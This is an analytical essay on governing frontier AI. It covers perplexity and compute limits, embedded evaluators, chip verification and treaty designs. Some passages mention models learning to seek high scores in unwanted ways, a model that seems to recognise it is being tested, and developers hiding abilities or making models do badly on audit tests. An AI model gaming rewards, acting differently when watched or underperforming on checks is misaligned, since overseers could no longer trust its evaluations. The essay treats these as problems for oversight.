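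In reinforcement learning, which follows the first stage of training, the model writes many attempts at each task, using about two operations per parameter per token, and may learn from only a few of them. A law also has to specify whether the discarded attempts count. backslashN notes that Anthropic's figures include later training, but another developer could leave it out and report a much smaller total.

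Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It would still need enormous compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A rule based on a company's total stock of chips would therefore stay effective for longer than one based on a single training run, although it would also cover companies that use their chips only to serve customers.

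### Predicting text

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. If those probabilities were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 for three tokens, the loss would be about 0.77. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.15, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity both fall as prediction improves.

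On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own record as a first step. He wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity (the loss) on OpenAI's test falls to about 0.68–0.70, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

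OpenAI is already close to that range. Its strongest unreleased model reached a loss of 0.732 in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, estimates that the loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate the next models would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, so developers would have to agree on a limit of 0.70 by early 2027.

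On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, included limits of this kind in a broader proposal. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

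Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure, because it falls whether a developer uses more chips or better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point. A developer can also measure perplexity before starting reinforcement learning. The test costs about $400 for a model with 10¹² parameters. Running such a model over 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 139 hours on one H100 at 40 per cent of full speed, at $3 an hour.

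The results are hard to compare across companies, however. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 120 on the same passage. The one that divides it into 130 tokens has an average loss of 0.92 per token, and the one that divides it into 180 has an average of 0.67. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies also use different test material. OpenAI tests on its own code, for example. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily prepare one set of texts for everyone. The third party would have to keep the texts secret, or a developer could train its model to do badly on them.

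### Anthropic's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The figures below, reported by 机器之心, compare OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

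| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's test | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a considerably more capable model. Similarly, three successive Claude models had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for closed models, the limit would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would hold exactly, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining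 would put more effort into everything else.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can easily make its loss look worse. It could change how it adjusts the learning rate near the end of pretraining, or train the model partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. Neither change necessarily weakens the finished product. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example, a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns that letter a probability of zero, so the first Z in the test makes its loss infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but to detect subtler ones, experts would have to read the training code, examine the data and perhaps retrain the model to reveal abilities that the developer had hidden. They could still disagree about what counts as cheating, because a developer may have good reasons to change its training method.

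A bank wants its capital ratio to look good because lenders care about it, whereas no customer cares about a model's perplexity. Kaplan thinks a general capability score is harder to manipulate, since a developer that wants to look less capable must either sell a worse product or lie. That argument works for models on sale but is weaker for models a company keeps for its own research, because the company can make those models do badly on a test without losing sales.

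Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to seek high scores in unwanted ways. In the company's automated audits, where a lower score means less misbehaviour, its smallest recent model scored 3.19 and its largest 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model seemed best at recognising that it was being tested. OpenAI is more worried about pretraining, because newer models are becoming harder to oversee as pretraining improves.

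Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still think a limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worry more about algorithms that companies discover but cannot yet use. A company that broke the limit after two years could apply two years of discoveries at once. The extra profit from holding out (D in the compliance test) therefore grows for as long as the others comply.

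Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their exchange suggests, since Pachocki never proposed relying on perplexity alone. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Most of these checks require access to models the public has never seen.

### Evaluators inside the companies

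Tests of public models can miss a developer's most capable ones. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, nearly seven points above the best model it had released, according to 机器之心. Anthropic also promised that month to delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Someone with access to a company's computing records can tell whether it has kept such a promise, which is hard to do from outside.

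In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

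Evaluators inside a lab have access comparable to a bank examiner's, so they can look for the tricks that make a perplexity score unreliable. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can only publish what they find, and they depend on the companies' continued consent, which gives those who expect to need access again a reason to soften their criticism.

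Redactions also make compliance harder to check, because a reader cannot tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a legitimate secret, such as a training method that a competitor could copy, or an embarrassing result. Evaluators could reduce this problem by stating whether a redaction changed their conclusions. Delay also makes reports less useful. A warning about an internal model helps much less if it is published after the company has spent three months using that model to build the next one.

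Employing evaluators also costs more than doing a calculation. Six people cannot follow everything at a company with thousands of employees, and few outsiders have the skills for this work. METR already works at both companies. A regulator that wanted the same access to twenty developers would need more than a hundred such people, and would compete with the developers to hire them.

These arrangements are voluntary, and they cover developers in the country that already leads in AI. No evaluator has comparable access to Moonshot or DeepSeek through them. Foreigners can test those companies' published models but cannot observe their training runs. A Chinese official might also doubt a reassuring report on Anthropic by an American organisation whose access depends on Anthropic. FATF members, by contrast, submit to one another's assessors, which makes it easier for them to ask the same of outsiders.

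### Verifying chips across borders

Chips give a foreign inspector something physical to check. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Large clusters also use enough power to be noticeable. If each H100 chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 96,000 of them use about 134 megawatts.

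Scher and colleagues divide verification into three tasks. Governments would first find the chips that already exist, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would then track new chips as they leave the factory. Finally, they would monitor what the chips do, starting with whether they are training a model or running an existing one.

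One method for the last task, which Belfield credits to Shavit (2023), is for an auditor to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. This method protects the owner's secrets because the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

Random checks are good at finding large violations but often miss small ones. Suppose a data centre secretly uses 5 per cent of its chips for a forbidden run, and all of those chips fail the challenge. If an auditor tests 60 chips at random, the chance of catching at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. The size of the data centre hardly affects this result. But if the secret run uses only 0.5 per cent of the chips, the chance falls to about 26 per cent, and the auditor would need about 600 checks to raise it to 95 per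 cent.

None of these checks works on a chip that the auditor doesn't know about. At the end of 2026 governments were far from knowing where all the chips were, as the Megaspeed case showed, and Congress was still debating whether exported chips must support location checks. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their full plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but they warned that advances in AI could weaken it. Nobody had tested whether the plan was sufficient, because too many states and companies would have to cooperate.

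Hidden chips matter more if frontier models need less compute. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, about 8,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. They would use roughly 11 megawatts, as an ordinary commercial data centre might. Epoch AI's median estimate is that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved more than eighty times as many H100-equivalents to China as the 8,000 needed. If better algorithms cut the compute requirement to a third, about 2,700 chips would be enough.

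In the discussion that backslashN started, one user concluded that secret projects would be easier than advocates of an agreement to pause AI development had assumed, so a pause would not last as long as they expected. The reply about Anthropic's strongest models partly answers this, because the most dangerous abilities may still require much larger training runs. A secret project would also have to steal the efficient methods or develop them itself, and developing them would take many more chips for experiments than for the final training run.

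### Behaviour and small experiments

Rules about large clusters are therefore the closest AI equivalent to a capital ratio. A government could require every owner of more than 10,000 advanced chips to report where the chips are, who rents them and how many operations the largest job uses. Suppliers' records, electricity use and random inspections could expose a false report, and the owner would pay for most of the paperwork.

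A rule about a model's behaviour, such as a ban on releasing models that help attackers break into computers, is much harder to check. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of every 10,000. An evaluator who runs 10,000 test conversations has only about a 63 per cent chance of seeing it. If the evaluator sees it, the developer can reply that the test was unrealistic or that it has since fixed the fault. A developer can change a hosted model overnight, so a good result may apply only to the version tested. Evaluators can also get different results from the same model, depending on how hard they try to get round its safeguards. That makes a club more likely to punish a developer that has complied.

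Small-scale research is even harder to observe. Scher and colleagues would prohibit some research into better algorithms, because new methods could make their compute limits useless. But a researcher can test an idea on a few chips that look no different from those of a university laboratory or a small start-up. The plan therefore relies on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers, who need protection from their employers and, in some countries, from their governments.

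Under the compliance test, if complying costs an outsider 25 and exclusion costs it 80, it will comply when the chance of detection and punishment is above about 31 per cent. Inspectors might reach that level for a cluster of 50,000 chips. If they found only one forbidden research project in twenty, exclusion would have to cost more than 500 to make the outsider comply.

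## Coalitions and treaty proposals that would use these levers on non-members

A single government can rarely threaten a loss large enough to deter violations that are unlikely to be detected, and other suppliers can sell what it withholds. Most proposals for binding non-members in AI therefore begin with a coalition. The largest existing one, Pax Silica, includes most of the states that govern the chip supply chain. Its members have agreed to protect that supply chain but have no agreement on how safe an AI model should be.

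### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate the supply of minerals, energy, chips and infrastructure for AI. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan as members. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, 35 governments signed a statement on AI opportunity. The statement favoured pro-growth policies over restrictions, according to IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

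On 15 November ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The declaration covers economic coercion, disruption and unauthorised transfers of technology, but does not name China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that it leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

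No published account of the declaration mentions a safety rule for AI models. None of the working groups covers how developers test their models, and nothing in the reported commitments would stop a lab in a signatory country from releasing a model that helps attackers break into a hospital. The declaration promises to keep supplies flowing and to keep the technology from rivals. That kind of security overlaps with model safety in places, since a working group on technology security could, for example, ask labs to protect their models' weights from theft. But Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, presented it at the Hudson Institute as part of a race to make American-led systems "the global default".

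Pax Silica also has little to take away from outsiders. The closest it comes to conditional access is a cargo-checking project that the State Department wants to start in Panama, at a cost of up to $50 million. Software would rate the risk of each shipment, and cargo that qualified would pass through customs faster. A company whose cargo did not qualify would lose time but could still make the sale. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that the department had chosen anyone to build the system.

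Signing the declaration did not protect Singapore's own access to advanced chips. On 16 November, the day after Singapore signed, the United States made it one of five countries to which exporters need a licence to send them, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Two days later the two governments agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access", according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Washington can fairly reply that a signature does not stop smuggling, and that Megaspeed has its headquarters in Singapore. Still, a government deciding whether to join would notice that Singapore faced the same licence requirement as four countries that had not signed.

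The licence requirement may also have achieved more than the coalition. The vice commerce minister of Thailand, one of the other four countries, said it did not want to be a hub for sending chips on to China and would examine data centres more closely (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Thailand has only promised this, but it did so within a day and without having signed the declaration.

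China objected to the declaration at once. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and said countries should not form closed and exclusive circles around it, according to CCTV News. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, added that excluding China would raise costs and deprive the signatories' companies of a market. An American official had described Pax Silica at its start as "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY. By August, however, the State Department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the June statement to choose between the American coalition and a competing Chinese framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026).

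### Four designs for a safety rule

Researchers have proposed agreements that would go further by tying safety rules to trade, chips or both. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, as FATF rates countries rather than individual banks. To be certified, a state would need a regulator that holds developers to an agreed minimum standard. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips. The proposal excludes AI that governments build for military and intelligence use, because Trager and colleagues expect agreement on it to take longer.

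Belfield's proposal uses chips as its only lever. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would certify each state's rules for frontier AI, and under a Secure Chips Agreement a state without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. Governments would first number and register every such chip, then record each change of owner and carry out random audits, and later add security features to the chips. They would tie chip sales to the agency's findings only after these steps. The agency would grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes, which began among the United States and its allies.

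Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The agreement would restrict large training runs and some research, and aim to cover every country. Members would deny holdouts chips and the means to make them, and could add economic sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, members would disrupt the holdout's project.

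The fourth design comes from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) argues that the bank rules adopted after the crisis of 2007–08 are a closer match for AI than civil aviation, the usual comparison. After that crisis, governments agreed on stricter standards for the few banks whose failure could endanger the whole system, and left most other banking rules to each country. A binding AI agreement would likewise cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply to models that took between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations to train and also showed abilities well beyond earlier ones. Countries could cooperate voluntarily on test methods and incident reports, and would decide everything else for themselves.

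| Design | Who writes the rule | Who must follow it | What a non-member loses | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A new organisation, with frontier and other states on its board | Certified states, which regulate their own developers | Exports that involve its AI, and possibly chips | The organisation checks states, and states check developers |
| Belfield | An international agency | States that want advanced chips | Advanced chips | National regulators and the agency, including inspections of data centres |
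| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Every state | Chips and chipmaking equipment, then trade and travel | A technical body, and both powers' own intelligence services |
| Stauffacher | Governments negotiating at the United Nations | States that join, for their most advanced models | No stated penalty | No stated inspector, though a UN scientific panel would review the threshold |

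### What a holdout would lose

The import ban in Trager and colleagues' design threatens the largest loss, because most countries earn far more from exports than they could from a cluster of AI chips. It is also the hardest to apply. If a furniture maker in a certified country plans its deliveries with an open-weight model downloaded from an uncertified one, a customs officer cannot detect this by inspecting the furniture. Members could limit the ban to goods that contain a model, such as cars and phones, which would make it easier to check but would reduce L, the value of access in the compliance test. Banning everything from an uncertified country would also be simple to check, but it would hurt members' own importers, and against a country as large as China it would invite retaliation through limits on rare earth exports.

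Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of each member's own certificate. Suppose a member gains 3 a year by importing from an uncertified state, and its certificate is worth 50. If nobody else objects, it has no reason to turn away the goods. If it could lose its certificate for buying them, it would stop once it thought the chance of losing it was above 6 per cent. Governments usually struggle to coordinate punishment, but under this rule members would punish by default and would have to coordinate to avoid it.

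The condition should work well on small and medium-sized members. It is less convincing for the largest, because if the others decertified the United States, for example, they would have to give up American AI. When American firms were selling anonymous shell companies in breach of FATF's standards, banks in every country depended on New York, and nobody cut the United States off.

Refusing to sell chips is much easier than banning imports, because only a few companies make chips. But a country with no plans for large clusters would lose almost nothing, as with the American diffusion rule of 2025. Belfield also says the idea would be much less attractive after certain developments, including significantly better algorithms and training spread over many sites. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which suggests that algorithms have already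 improved a good deal. A country that wants to run models for millions of people would still need chips, so an agreement might constrain commercial use for longer than it constrains training.

Scher and colleagues need stronger penalties because they cannot accept even one holdout able to build superintelligence. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. A financial club can tolerate a few havens because each hides only part of the world's money. Suppose twenty countries could attempt a forbidden project, each with a 95 per cent chance of complying. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all twenty comply is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The proposal therefore goes beyond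 exclusion to disrupting projects, which does not depend on the outsider choosing to comply. Disruption is also much closer to an act of war than anything the Basel Committee or FATF can do.

Stauffacher's proposal has the opposite difficulty, because it would take nothing from a country that refused to join and so could bind only those that consented. Consent was enough for the largest banks because every bank on the list of systemically important banks has its headquarters in a country with a seat on the Basel Committee. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement that included both countries would leave few developers outside it at first. Without China, it could not reach Moonshot or DeepSeek. The threshold could also miss models it is meant to cover. It combines compute with demonstrated ability, so a model trained efficiently with 8 × 10²⁵ operations might fall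 outside it, however capable the model was. Stauffacher notes that bank supervisors avoid this problem by using judgement as well as numbers.

### Who would do the checking

None of the four designs has a measure like the capital ratio that covers everything it regulates. Under Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, foreign inspectors would check a state's regulator, which would check developers. This protects developers' secrets, and the organisation could monitor companies directly for states that lacked the staff. But a government with one successful AI company has good reason to be lenient with it. Assessors could then find that the law is adequate but the regulator hardly applies it, as FATF assessors often do.

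Belfield's proposed inspections of chips and data centres would reduce this dependence on the regulator, as would the similar checks in the superintelligence agreement. The agreement also lets the United States and China gather their own information, so neither has to trust a common inspector. Other countries would have less reason for confidence, because they would have to rely on what the two powers chose to tell them, and each power might prefer not to disclose its own breaches.

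### Britain's Manchester Compact and Amodei's plan

Governments and companies have so far proposed less than the researchers. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a dedicated British law.

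The G20 would be a useful place to start because it includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU. But Britain has announced no penalty for countries that stay outside, and has not tied the compact to chips or market access. The compact could improve monitoring if members opened their developers to independent checks. It would reach outsiders only if G20 governments made its principles a condition of doing business with those countries.

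Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered more specific rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Evaluators inside a lab could check compliance with these rules better than any foreign inspector. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would bend regulation to their own advantage.

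A law of this kind would bind the labs that the government passing it can control, but would not by itself bind a lab in Beijing. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public closed models by 64 days when Moonshot published its weights, so an American lab that waited 75 days under such a law could lose a lead of that size in one generation. Elsewhere, Anthropic proposes keeping Chinese labs short of chips and stopping distillation, which it thinks could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Even the shorter lead would cover four waits of 90 days. But Chinese labs would then be further behind and still not bound by the same rules, so Beijing would have little reason to see the law as anything other than a way to manage America's lead.

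### One state can refuse, but all must keep a promise

The financial cases suggested that exclusion changes an outsider's conduct only when compliance restores its access. Governments can threaten to cut off chips more easily than they can promise to restore them. An advanced chip may need Dutch lithography machines, a Taiwanese factory, South Korean memory and American design software. Any government that controls a step with no substitute can block the chip on its own, so the outsider gets it only if all of those governments agree.

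Suppose an outsider that follows the rules can get chips only if four governments all keep a promise to supply it. If each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the promise and they decide independently, the outsider's chance of getting the chips is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If each has a 70 per cent chance, the outsider's chance falls to 24 per cent. In the earlier SWIFT example, an excluded outsider had reason to comply only if its chance of regaining access was above about 31 per cent, so four fairly reliable governments could still make an offer not worth accepting. In practice, the governments do not decide independently. The United States can press the others to refuse, so its reliability matters most, and it withdrew its last offer of chips in return for security conditions within four months of making it.

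Blocking a sale also requires governments to agree when a step in chipmaking has suppliers in more than one country. China can replace some American chipmaking machines with Japanese or Dutch ones unless all three governments block the sales. The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration included Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan, where TSMC is based, or the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026). Even if they all signed, the signatories would have agreed only to protect chips, and would still have to agree on what a foreign developer must do to receive them.

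If China joined the United States in such an agreement, as Scher and colleagues want, a holdout could buy chips from neither Nvidia nor Huawei, and neither country would publish new models above the limit for it to download. In the compliance test, s (the share of lost business that an outsider cannot replace) would therefore be close to 1. This design would make the hubs harder to bypass than any other, but it would also require the most from the two governments, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. They also admit their plan would give up America's lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and would impose costs on industry.

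Each proposal offers something different to countries that comply. Certified states would keep normal trade in AI products, while countries that comply with Belfield's proposal would get chips. The superintelligence agreement would offer security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which is a reasonable bargain for a country that never planned to train a frontier model but a poor one for a country that did.

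Stauffacher goes furthest, arguing that most nations will reject any binding agreement that doesn't give them access to AI. Stauffacher cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many developing countries think the nuclear powers gave them too little help. Stauffacher therefore wants early, funded help with AI through shared regional computing centres, open models as public goods, and money for electricity and training.

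Outsiders are more likely to believe a club's offer of help if the help comes early, but the club then has less to withhold later. Once members have shipped chips or published weights, they cannot take them back if the recipient breaks the rules. A provider can cut off rented compute in minutes, which preserves the club's leverage but gives outsiders reason to distrust the arrangement. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. A government that has seen this will want the hardware on its own territory. A club could compromise by sending enough chips for hospitals and universities at once and renting out the larger clusters, although that would put pressure mainly on countries with large AI ambitions.

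### Rules that outsiders did not write

A country may change its laws to keep buying chips without ever having had a vote on the rules it is meeting. The UN's advisory body on AI found in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the major initiatives on AI governance. Stauffacher, who cites the figure, proposes that governments negotiate the binding rules at the UN, where nearly every country has a seat. The banking precedent does not support that part of the proposal, because the rules for systemically important banks came from the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, where most countries have no seat.

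Trager and colleagues answer the objection by proposing that their organisation's board include technical experts, civil society and states without frontier developers. All UN members could contribute to the negotiations that set it up. They also suggest that a smaller group might start first, partly because the prospect of being left behind could persuade the rest to agree. Britain and the United States used the same method on bank capital in 1987, and countries that joined later mostly accepted the existing framework. Board seats would give later members more influence if the founders left the main standards open until those members had taken their seats.

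Scher and colleagues openly give the two strongest AI powers control. They say this reflects geopolitical reality, that a small council can change the rules quickly, and that other countries will sign once they understand the danger. The argument depends heavily on whether they are right about the danger. A country without a vote still gains from the ban if superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but if they have exaggerated the danger, the United States and China would have stopped everyone else from catching up and would also control the body that decides when to lift the ban.

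Stauffacher replies that the binding rules should be so narrow that they hardly restrict anyone's development, and should apply according to what a model can do, regardless of who built it. This is persuasive for loss of control, which no government wants, but less so for military misuse, because a government may consider its own use legitimate and its rival's dangerous. A capability test would at least treat American and Chinese models alike, unlike a chip rule based on where a customer's parent company is headquartered.

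Outsiders' lack of a vote must also be weighed against the interests of people a foreign model could harm. Trager and colleagues point out that someone could release an AI-designed biological agent far from where the model was built. Its victims would also have had no say in the developer's safety rules. This is a strong reason for some countries to act before all agree, but only on rules that reduce such harm, and it does not justify using the same levers to win customers for American AI.

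A government's membership in a coalition also doesn't mean its people agree. The Philippines belongs to Pax Silica, yet tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against a planned technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).
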